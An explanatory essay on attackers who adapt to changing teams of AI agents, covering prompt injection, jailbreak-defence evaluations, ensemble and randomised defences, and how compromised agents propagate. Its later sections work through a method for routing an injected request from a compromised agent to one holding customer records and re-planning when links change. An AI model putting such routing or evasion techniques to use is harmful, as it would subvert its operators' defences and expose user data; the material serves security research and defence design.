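# Attackers That Adapt to Changing Groups of AI Agents, and Why Defences for Fixed Groups Struggle

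## Agent groups, attackers and what it means to adapt

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools and memory. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another, through messages or through a shared environment such as a folder of files. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that these agents may hold private information, may pursue their own goals or someone else's, and can adjust to what the others do. They often communicate in free-form language, whereas older distributed systems used messages in a fixed format.

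The members of such a system, and the connections between them, often change while it runs. An attacker who watches those changes can respond to them, and a defence designed for one fixed team may then fail.

A company might use a team of AI agents to write small programs. A planner splits each request into subtasks, a web reader looks up documentation, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer checks it before release. Halfway through one job, the planner finds that the program needs a database and adds a database specialist as a fifth agent. The planner is the team's orchestrator. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a design for personal assistants, defines an orchestrator as the agent that splits the task, selects which agents to dispatch and decides their order while the work is under way.

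The topology is the graph of which agent can send messages to which. If every agent talks only to the planner, the graph is a star. If the web reader passes its notes to the coder and the coder passes its program to the reviewer, it is a chain. Defaults differ between common frameworks, and *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) lists a chain for MetaGPT, a tree for AutoGen and a star for CAMEL. The grouping is broader than the topology and covers which agents work together at a given moment, in which roles and with which connections. An ensemble is narrower than a grouping. It is a set of models whose outputs a program combines into one decision. Three reviewers who vote on whether to release the code would be an ensemble inside the team.

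### Why safe agents can form an unsafe team

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They give four reasons. Agents know different things, so harm can pass through several of them without any one seeing enough to recognise it. Network effects turn a small local disturbance into a large one. The combined system can show a kind of agency that none of its members has. Shared state, such as a common memory, helps agents coordinate, but an attacker can also write to it.

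Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the claim to three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, and the rule that u1 and u2 together yield f, which is forbidden. An agent that holds only u1 or only u2 can never reach f, but a team that holds both can. In the running example, u1 might be access to customer records, which the database specialist brings when it joins, and u2 the ability to send data to outside websites, which the web reader already had. Together these make a leak possible, but a safety check on each agent alone would pass both.

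Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians knew the pattern, and security engineers have long studied how attackers combine privileges. It is less clear how often the pattern matters. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure measures how common the structure is, not how often it leads to harm.

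Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion for agents modelled as programs that ask a computer to run other programs. They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be decided, but it is PSPACE-complete and so, in practice, intractable in the worst case. An operator therefore cannot count on proving the whole team safe again each time a member joins.

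An experiment on commercial products shows how much one added member can matter. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, put a forged record into a store of files and asked Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, 180 questions about fictional facts. The forgery was a note in which a supposed senior archivist claimed that others had misread the genuine record. The strong orchestrator in Claude Code adopted the false answer once in 180 runs when it searched the files itself, and 20 times when it had to leave the reading to a weaker sub-agent. In Codex the count rose from 0 to 44. With a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, the counts were 0 and 1, so delegation alone does not explain the rise.

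A heavier attack, with five forged documents, raised Claude Code's failures from 1 to 75. The sub-agent's summaries seem to be part of the reason. An orchestrator that opened the forged file itself noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs, but the weaker sub-agent's report included that warning in only 96.

The result is narrower than non-compositionality because the weak model was not safe on its own. Reading alone, it accepted the archivist's note 22 times and the heavier forgery 136 times. The effect also depended on using forgeries that the orchestrator could catch unaided. Codex accepted another forgery, a notice of correction, in 172 of 180 runs without a sub-agent. Still, anyone who tested only the orchestrator against the archivist's note would have badly misjudged the team's safety.

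### Three ways a grouping can change

V is the set of agents in the team at a given moment, and E is the set of links between them. C is the set of compromised agents, the members of V that are under the attacker's influence and may behave arbitrarily. Researchers in distributed computing call such agents Byzantine. Honest agents follow their assigned protocol, though they may make mistakes. The three sets can change separately or together, and each can change for three kinds of reasons. In the table, "operator" means the people who run the team, and choices the planner makes during a job count as ordinary use.

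| What changes | Operator | Attacker | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs (V) | The company replaces the reviewer with a newer model | An outsider enrols an agent of their own, where the system admits newcomers | The planner adds the database specialist |
| Who can talk to whom (E) | The company cuts the link from web reader to coder | A compromised web reader persuades the planner to let it write to the reviewer directly | The planner routes the specialist's work straight to the reviewer |
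| Which members are compromised (C) | The company restores an agent from a clean copy | The attacker lets go of the web reader and takes over the coder | The web reader opens a page that someone poisoned months ago |

Agent groups are now commonly designed to change their members and connections. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes a move from fixed topologies to orchestrators that create sub-agents as they go. The survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025) describes parent agents that divide a task and create child agents for the pieces. The architecture in *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) replaces failed agents and changes the team's connections during a run. However, *DRAMA* (2025), which deals with teams of agents in physical or simulated spaces, observes that most frameworks for such teams keep capabilities and task allocations fixed, even though members may join,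 leave or fail.

The operator can usually read V and E from the system's logs, but has to infer C from behaviour because no log records it.

### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attacker makes every choice before seeing the defence or the grouping. An adaptive attacker chooses each step after observing the defence, its responses or the current grouping.

Distributed computing has a precise version of this distinction. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, study how n computers can agree on a bit even though an adversary controls up to t of them. A static adversary picks its computers before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one picks them during the run, based on what has happened so far. *Multi-party Quantum Computation*, a thesis on cryptographic protocols, gives a simple example in which the participants elect a small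 committee to decide something, and the adversary waits for the election and then corrupts the committee. Against the software team, the same attacker would wait to learn which agent makes the final decision on release.

An attacker's observations matter as much as its timing. *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (2021) distinguishes adversaries that observe the state of every participant, only the results of current interactions, or only who is taking part in them. Dufoulon and Pandurangan assume a very strong adversary, which acts with full knowledge of the network, including the random choices that honest computers have just made in the current round. An attacker of a language-model team usually starts with much less information and has to discover the rest. In *WebWeaver* (2026), the attacker controls one arbitrary agent and reconstructs the team's topology from the content of the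 conversations, without asking any agent for its identity.

An attacker benefits from waiting only if it learns something by doing so. Dufoulon and Pandurangan note that adaptive and static adversaries are equally strong against protocols without random choices, because the whole run is determined at the start. Some randomised protocols finish in about log n rounds against a static adversary, whereas an adaptive one can force at least on the order of t/√(n log n) rounds. Language-model agents sample their outputs at random and teams recruit members as they go, so an attacker can learn a lot by waiting. But the size of the gap does not carry over to most agent teams, because the theorem concerns computers that all know one another and exchange messages in fixed rounds.

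The corruption budget is the largest number or share of agents that a designer assumes an attacker can control at one time. Dufoulon and Pandurangan require that fewer than a third of the agents be compromised (t < n/3), which is the best any protocol can do against their all-seeing adversary. Under this limit, a team of four or five can tolerate one compromised agent. If a team of four has a compromised web reader and a compromised database specialist joins, two of the five agents are compromised and the team is over the limit.

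Budgets also differ in whether they apply to the whole run or to each moment. Dufoulon and Pandurangan count every computer corrupted at any point in the run. The strongest adversary in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) may take over every machine during a run, as long as the set it holds at any one moment stays within bounds. *Synchrony/Asynchrony vs. Stationary/Mobile?* (2023) calls this kind of attacker mobile. An attacker with a budget of one could therefore be limited to the same agent for the whole run or be able to corrupt all five agents in turn.

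### Adapting to a defence, adapting to a grouping

In work on language models, an "adaptive" attack is usually one that adapts to the defence. *AgentSys* (2026) tests its defence against prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an agent will read) with attackers who know how the defence works. One attack used a handwritten text aimed at the check on what a worker agent may return; in the other, an attacking model rewrote its text after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses "adaptive" in the same sense for attacks on defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adapting in this sense does not require the attacker to know which agents are in the group.

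An attack that works on a single agent can fail against a team if the attacker ignores how the team is arranged. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* reports two attacks that succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts on single agents, depending on the attack and the model. Neither succeeded in any attempt against Magentic-One, a multi-agent system running the same models. The two platforms differ in more than the number of agents, so the team's arrangement may not fully explain the drop to zero, but the drop gives attackers good reason to study that arrangement.

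An attacker may adapt to the defence, to the grouping, to both or to neither. Someone who leaves a poisoned page online and never changes it adapts to neither. Someone who rewords the page until the web reader's filter lets it through adapts to the defence. Someone who holds back the original page until the database specialist joins adapts to the grouping. A patient attacker would do both. An attacker can also assemble its own grouping from models that are each safe on their own.

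### What a defence may hold fixed

Anyone who builds a defence must describe the team, and that description can treat some things as fixed even though they later change. Five of these things matter here.

1. The members. *G-Safeguard* (2025), a detector for compromised agents, represents the team as a graph of N agents and searches for the attacked ones among them. Access control has a similar difficulty: Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that its frameworks assign permissions to roles conceived for people, while a system may spawn an agent and discard it minutes later.
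2. The connections. Once *G-Safeguard* has found the attacked agents, its remedy is to cut links in the graph, which presupposes an up-to-date map of them.
3. The number of compromised agents. The default test of *SAIGuard* (2026), another defence for agent teams, has eight agents and three attack instances, although other tests vary the size and topology of the team. The condition t < n/3 is the same kind of assumption in the form of a theorem.
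4. The look of normal behaviour. The detector in *BlindGuard* (2025) flagged a harmless agent at the centre of a star. Cutting that agent's outgoing links did stop the attack from spreading, but in a star those links are also the only route from one outer agent to another.
5. The meaning of past behaviour. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) scores how far each agent deserves belief, and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gives less weight to agents that have proved unreliable, while leaving adaptive adversaries to future work. A good record is informative only while the same agent, under the same control, stands behind it. The database specialist has no record at all, and a coder that fell to the attacker this morning still has the record of an honest one.

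The thesis to test is that each of these five becomes something the attacker can exploit once it changes.

Changes to a group can also hurt the attacker by making what it knows out of date. *Illusion* (2026) argues that a leaked topology lets attackers identify the agents that have high privileges and those that collect everyone's results, and so mount stronger attacks than they could without it. If so, changing the topology should make the leaked information useless. *Illusion* and *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) both try to keep attackers from learning the topology by disguising it rather than changing it, so they support this point only indirectly.

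*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A program re-optimised the communication links in a team that contained fake agents. In the paper's example, the normal agents ended up reading no messages from the fake ones. Some fake agents could still receive messages, which the paper relates to a limited training budget, and these agents may learn something about the new arrangement. The effect of a change then depends largely on who learns of it first and how long the new grouping lasts.

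## Why a fixed ensemble of models fails against an attacker who knows it

A group that never changes is the easiest to analyse. Suppose the software company replaces its single reviewer with five models that vote on whether to release each program. The attacker controls none of them and can only submit harmful programs, hoping that at least three reviewers approve one. An honest majority doesn't prevent this, because honest reviewers can all make the same mistake.

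Say that a harmful program gets past each reviewer 10% of the time. If the five err independently, the chance that three or more err on the same program is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. Voting has cut the risk to less than a tenth of what it was. If the five always err on the same programs, the majority errs 10% of the time and four of the reviewers are a waste of money. It can get worse than that. Five reviewers with a 10% error rate cast half a wrong vote per program on average, and a wrong majority needs only three wrong votes, so the majority could err in up to one case in six. This happens when wrong votes always arrive in exactly threes, which is what an economical attacker would aim for.

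Repeated tries help the attacker even when the models' errors are independent. If each try has a 0.86% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99144¹⁰⁰, or about 58%.

The company could adopt a stricter rule under which any one objection blocks the release. A harmful program would then get through only if all five reviewers missed it, which would happen once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent but in 10% of cases if their errors coincided. The stricter rule would also raise the false positive rate. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless programs, the five together flag up to 10% of them.

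An attacker who knows the reviewers will pick programs on which their errors coincide, even though it may be fair to assume that those errors are independent for programs that arrive by chance.

### One objective over all the members

Researchers worked out how to do this on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the classifier now gives the wrong label. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute how its output responds to a change in any pixel. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, start from an attack on one classifier F, which searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

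‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y*).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original image x. J is a penalty that falls as F moves towards y*, the label the attacker wants, and c sets its weight. The attack on an ensemble has four steps.

1. The attacker works out what it takes for the whole ensemble to fail. It may need a majority of wrong votes, a unanimous wrong answer, or silence from every detector.
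2. It writes that condition as one number. To get a unanimous wrong answer, it replaces the single penalty with a sum over members, Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*). Where any detector can block the image, it uses the score of the most suspicious one, max Dⱼ(x′).
3. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this number, and repeats, often hundreds of times.
4. It runs the full ensemble on the result. If the ensemble still holds, the attacker starts again from a different random point.

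The attacker's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of models in the ensemble, because each step of the attack has to consult all of them. It does not multiply with each added model, as one might expect if the models' errors were independent.

If a member is hidden, the attacker can leave it out of the sum and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others too. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that classifiers trained to resist attacks were still fooled by images computed on undefended models. It proposed adding such images to the training data, and its most robust model won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences.

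He et al. measured transfer among three detectors of adversarial images. Two were classifiers trained to recognise such images, and the third estimated how typical an image looked in the last hidden layer of the network. Images tuned against either trained detector fooled the other about half the time (43% and 51%) and fooled the typicality detector more than 90% of the time. Images tuned against the typicality detector fooled the trained ones only 21% and 18% of the time. An attacker who can see only one of the three would therefore gain much more from seeing a trained detector.

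### Combined defences for image classifiers

He and colleagues applied the joint attack to three combined defences and, against two of them, found adversarial images for every original they tried. One of the three, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence. On handwritten digits, the average distortion needed for a successful attack was 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with colour reduction and smoothing combined. On small colour photographs, the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone, needing an average distortion of 0.60 rather than 0.95.

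The second defence combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on classes that attackers often confuse, and raised the distortion an attacker needed by 81%. The third flagged an image if any of the three detectors from the transfer test flagged it, and raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. Even with these increases, the altered images looked unchanged to a person. A defender who had multiplied the detectors' error rates would have expected much stronger protection.

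*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful. It accepts that two or three input transformations will not stop every type of attack. But because different transformations stop different types, it argues that many varied weak defences, combined by vote, can cover one another's gaps. A joint attack is harder to stop this way because it searches for a gap that the whole collection leaves.

By 2020 most designers of defences were testing against adaptive attackers, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined. Three were ensembles. One trained each member on a different yes-or-no division of the classes, so that the pattern of answers worked like an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%, which the new attack cut to less than 5%. Another took a majority vote among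 three models of different numerical precision. Fooling two of them would have been enough, but the attack simply averaged all three models' probabilities, and it cut accuracy to 1.5%.

The remaining ensemble used a training penalty to make its members more diverse, and its designers had reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues began by strengthening the existing attack. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 iterations instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and a different type of search lowered it to 0%. Most of the apparent robustness had come from stopping the attack too early. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that claims for diversity need testing against much stronger attacks, but they do not rule out that it has value.

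### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which repeated the exercise for language models. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks (a user's attempts to get forbidden output) and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

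All the attacks use one of four versions of the same loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising texts and updates its method.

- Gradient attacks compute which changes of wording would most improve the score. The researchers find these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model sends a text, sees the response and its score, and tries again for five rounds. The results of 32 such sessions per case then adjust the model's own weights.
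- An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts, which another language model rewrites in the light of earlier failures. It had up to 800 queries for each case.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions mark or repeat the text that the model should trust | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 96% to 98% |
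| Training | The developer trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector examines the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret check | A hidden test looks for signs that the input has taken over the model | MELON, 76% without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

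The filter results are the most relevant to ensembles, because a filter and the model behind it already form an ensemble of two, and the attacker has to get past both. In these tests the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which a deployed product might not reveal. The paper reports that its attacks still worked when several guardrails were combined, but it gives figures only for individual defences.

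Some combinations of model and defence did better than the headline result suggests. With no added defence, the search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Spotlighting lowered that to 47% without reducing the share of ordinary tasks the model completed. PIGuard lowered the success rate to 49%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 72% to 54%. The researchers expect a larger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested. They left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against them, but such designs suit fewer tasks.

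A static test would have missed nearly all of this. The standard injection text in AgentDojo, the benchmark used for most of these figures, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which makes it less likely that the attacks fooled an automated judge rather than the defences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack that tries many candidates is more likely to hit a response that such a judge wrongly counts as harmful.

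The contest also illustrates how a defence can block most attempts and still fail when attackers keep trying. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON cut that to 0.4%. But in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

### Panels of filters and judges

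Developers increasingly use language models as judges that score or approve the output of other models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 judge models and found weaknesses across tasks and model families. Changing only the judge's instruction template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Five different models could therefore have the same weakness if they all use one badly chosen template.

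*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive search fooled single judges in up to 73.8% of attempts. Success rates across the attacks were lower against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, at 25.3% to 45.7%. Attacks transferred between open models at rates of 50.5% to 62.6%.

Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority vote, and an attack that fools one judge fools each of the others half the time. The attacker then needs only one more vote, and gets it 75% of the time if the other two judges err independently, or 50% of the time if they err together. If the attacker has not yet tuned the attack to the other two judges, the panel therefore stops between a quarter and a half of the attacks that fool its weakest known member.

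Panels can still do well on attacks that are already in circulation. *CourtGuard* (2026) has several agents argue over whether a prompt breaks a written policy, and compares this system with single filters on nine attack methods. On one of them, a set named "Adaptive Attacks", CourtGuard reached a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms), whereas the filter ShieldGemma scored below 0.20. Despite the set's name, this result shows that CourtGuard can recognise existing attacks, and is only weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises against it.

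Adding a member that is not a language model may strengthen an ensemble more than adding another language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to get a model to reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held used ordinary program code to check each response before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Models from three companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all revealed every secret under their default settings, so buying from several suppliers would not by itself have solved the problem. But a program can recognise a leaked secret far more easily than it can recognise subtly harmful code, which is what the reviewers in the software team have to do.

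### Choosing a model at random

If the attacker tunes its input to a known ensemble, the obvious fix is to make the ensemble unpredictable. The company could pick one of its five reviewers at random for each program, or use a different one each day. Designs that keep changing their configuration are called moving-target defences.

Some early work supports randomising the defence. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomised both the training and the use of detectors and reported better resistance in spam filtering and intrusion detection. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) randomised the feedback that attackers received from their probes, which lowered their effective attack rate by 22.9% on average. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*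 (2021) proved robustness guarantees for a general class of randomised classifiers.

An attacker who cannot predict the draw can still optimise its average result. If r stands for the random choice and L for a score of how well the attack does, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

E_r[L(f_r(x′))] ≈ (1/n) Σ L(f_rᵢ(x′)).

In practice, the attacker makes n random draws of its own, averages the scores and adjusts its input to improve the average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. With only five reviewers, the attacker can compute the average exactly without sampling. If an input fools all five, the random draw makes no difference.

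Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that testing a randomised ensemble with an attack that maximises the average loss can make the defence look better than it is. Suppose a system picks one of two classifiers at random, and each is right whenever it gives the correct label a probability above 0.5. Input A lowers that probability to 0.4 in the first classifier and leaves it at 0.95 in the second, so it fools the system half the time. Input B lowers both to 0.55 and fools neither. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which averages 0.48 for A and 0.60 for B. An attacker who maximises the average loss will therefore choose B and report that the defence held.

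Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that avoids this problem. It takes the classifiers one at a time, finds a change that would fool each, and keeps the change only if the average accuracy of the ensemble does not rise. They tried it on a published defence that picks one of two models at random. The averaged attack had left the ensemble with 61.1% accuracy on small colour photographs, above the 45.7% of a single model trained to resist attacks. The new attack left it with 40.7%. Across five network architectures and four datasets, the random pair always did worse than the single model, and it was best to use the stronger of the pair's two models every time.

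They also built a random ensemble from three models trained so that attacks on one rarely worked on another. Each model resisted about 87% of the attacks tuned to another. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under the new one. Low transfer means that an input tuned to one model seldom fools the others, but it does not rule out a different input tuned to all of them.

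Randomness also creates a weakness that a fixed system does not have. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who resubmits exactly the same input. If a random defence labels that input correctly with probability p each time, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. A defence that is right 99% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 repetitions. A fixed defence gives the same answer every time. In experiments with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, accuracy fell as the attacker repeated the input, but stayed level when the defence reused the same noise.

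They argue more generally that such defences are robust because of their other parts, such as the averaging, and that randomness adds little against an attacker with full knowledge. Two of the three defences they tested support this. Variation did help the third, which cleans images with a separate model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with full randomness, so alternating two patterns worked nearly as well as full randomness.

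### When rotation helps

Whether to take a vote or draw members at random depends on how many members a single input can fool. The table gives the attacker's chance of success against five reviewers, assuming each reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same input.

| Reviewers the input fools | Majority vote | Any objection blocks | One reviewer at random, 1 try | One reviewer at random, 10 tries |
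|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 99% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A random draw beats the majority vote only if the attacker can fool three or four of the five reviewers, and even then only for the first few tries. If the attacker can fool just one or two, the attack would certainly fail against a majority vote but is likely to succeed against a random draw over repeated tries. The strictest rule does at least as well as the others in every row, but it produces more false positives.

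Rotation therefore needs members that fail differently, so that no single input fools most of them. The choice of member must also be secret. Dbouk and Shanbhag define their random ensembles so that the choice of model does not depend on the input and no attacker can tamper with it. A deployed team may not be able to keep the choice secret, for example if each reviewer has a recognisable style of comment. An attacker could then tell which reviewer is active and wait for one it has already fooled.

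The number of tries an attacker gets matters as much. Where the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. If the reviewer changes once a day and an attacker can send a thousand programs a day, each day's reviewer is effectively a fixed target. An attacker with its own copies of the reviewers can tune its input offline and needs hardly any queries. If the company blocks an account after two rejected programs, a secret draw gives much more protection, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

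The company can store its verdict on each program and return the same verdict whenever that exact program is resubmitted, so the attacker doesn't get a new draw. This helps less with text and code than with images, because an attacker can rename a variable and resubmit the program to get one.

An attacker's success also depends on what it learns from each failure. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness helps against attackers who have no access to the model and must search by sending queries, because noisy answers mislead the search. Withholding feedback may work better still. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a test of layered prompts, the least informed attacker received only an ordinary reply and could not tell from it whether its injection had survived. No attacker in the test managed to authorise a forbidden action, but this cannot be attributed to secrecy because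 the fully informed attackers failed too. The test covered 30 scenarios with a budget of 10, a much smaller effort than the search against the twelve defences, which used 800 queries per case.

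## Finding a route through a team whose connections change

An attacker facing a panel of reviewers can submit its program to them directly, but in a team, the agent most worth attacking may never read anything from outside. In the software team, the database specialist holds the customer records and takes messages only from its colleagues. An attacker who has compromised the web reader must therefore get a request passed from agent to agent until the specialist acts on it.

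Fooling the first agent is often not enough. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Tipping the Dominos* (later retitled *Don't Trust Your Upstream*) that the two single-agent attacks that failed against Magentic-One also scored zero against two other systems, LangManus and OWL. In one LangManus run, a deceptive pop-up planted its instruction in the browsing agent, but the instruction never reached the agent that could delete files. The researchers then wrote an instruction that would look like an ordinary subtask to the supervisor, the planner and the file manager in turn, and the file manager deleted a file.

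Team boundaries do not always stop single-agent attacks. Crescendo, one of the two attacks that failed, leads a model towards forbidden output over several turns. It succeeded 63.1% of the time in *ATLAS* (2026), a study of attacks on teams that handle finance, software operations, healthcare and security. The studies used different models, goals and teams, and the agents in *ATLAS* are designed to hand work to more privileged agents. How well a boundary stops attacks seems to depend on how readily the agents behind it accept delegated work.

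### The steps of a routed attack

An attacker who wants to reach a distant agent can work through five steps.

1. Infer the topology. Many frameworks publish their code, and agents sometimes reveal their instructions. *WebWeaver*, which works from the content of conversations, was about 60% more accurate than earlier methods when the team was actively hiding its structure.
2. Estimate, for each link, how likely the receiving agent is to pass the request on or, if it is the target, to carry it out.
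3. Choose the route with the best overall chance.
4. Observe the result, which may be a tool call, a refusal or nothing at all.
5. Revise the map and the estimates, then choose again.

Only steps 4 and 5 let an attacker respond to a change in the team. An attacker who stops after step 3 may have an excellent plan, but only for the team as it was before the change. Steps 4 and 5 can also matter when the team stays the same. Jain, Hartmann and Li found that the first attempt alone succeeded in only 0% to 1% of cases in *Adaptive Adversaries*, their benchmark for attackers that learn from earlier responses.

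### The best route as a shortest path

Suppose an attacker has compromised the web reader (A) and wants the database specialist (E) to release customer records. The attacker's messages can reach E through the planner (B), or through the coder (C) and the reviewer (D). The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Link | Probability p that the request gets through | Cost, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
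| A to B, web reader to planner | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| B to E, planner to specialist | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| A to C, web reader to coder | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| C to D, coder to reviewer | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| D to E, reviewer to specialist | 0.9 | 0.105 |

If each link succeeds or fails independently, the probabilities along a route multiply:

A–B–E: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

A–C–D–E: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486

The longer route is better because it avoids the sceptical link between the planner and the specialist.

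With dozens of agents there are too many routes to list, but the attacker can turn the problem into one with a fast standard solution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the route with the largest product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ is also the one with the smallest sum

(−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + … + (−ln pₖ).

Since no probability exceeds 1, no cost is negative. The attacker can treat the costs as distances and look for the shortest path.

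Dijkstra's algorithm does this by always extending the search from the nearest agent it has not yet dealt with. From A, the planner is at distance 0.223 and the coder at 0.511. The search goes through the planner first and finds the specialist at 0.916. It then goes through the coder to the reviewer, at 0.616, and from there reaches the specialist at 0.722. That is shorter than 0.916, so the algorithm picks the route through the coder. Converting this distance back gives e^(−0.722) = 0.486.

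The independence assumption may fail if all five agents run the same model, because a request worded well enough to pass the hardest link may then pass all the others too. In the extreme case, a route's chance of success equals that of its hardest link, however many links it has. That gives 0.5 for the route through the planner and 0.6 for the other.

### What the attacker loses when a link disappears

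Now the operator removes the link from coder to reviewer, so its probability becomes zero and its weight in the search becomes infinite. An attack fixed on A–C–D–E can no longer succeed, but an attacker who runs the search again switches to A–B–E and still has a 0.40 chance of success.

This comparison may overstate the value of re-planning, because a cautious attacker could have chosen the planner's route from the start. Suppose the link from coder to reviewer is present at random in half of all attempts, and every other link is always present. An attack fixed on the longer route succeeds 24.3% of the time, while the cautious attacker, who always uses the shorter route, succeeds 40% of the time. An attacker who always knows which links are present succeeds 44.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the cautious one.

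Re-planning helps an attacker much more when every route is unreliable. Suppose exactly one of two links is in place on each attempt, either planner to specialist or coder to reviewer, with equal chances. The two fixed attacks now succeed 20% and 24.3% of the time, while the attacker who knows the topology still succeeds 44.3% of the time. A test of adaptive attackers should therefore include a static attacker that picks the most dependable route and another that picks the best route on the first day.

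The attacker must also notice the change. If it sees only that an attempt failed, it has to guess why. Even when the link from coder to reviewer is intact, attempts on the longer route fail 51.4% of the time, and in 78% of those failures the coder rejected the request at the start. The attacker could therefore easily mistake a missing link further along the route for a rejection by the coder.

Say the attacker begins with a 5% suspicion that the link has gone. By Bayes' rule, after k failures in a row the suspicion should be

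0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.514ᵏ).

This gives 9% after one failure, 17% after two and 28% after three. The attacker's estimate for the longer route falls from 0.486 to 0.441, 0.405 and then 0.350. It drops below the other route's 0.40 only after the third failure, so the attacker wastes three attempts before switching. An operator who changed the links more often than once every three attempts could keep this attacker's map permanently out of date. An attacker who can read the new links from the agents' conversations would switch at once.

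### Plans made for a given network

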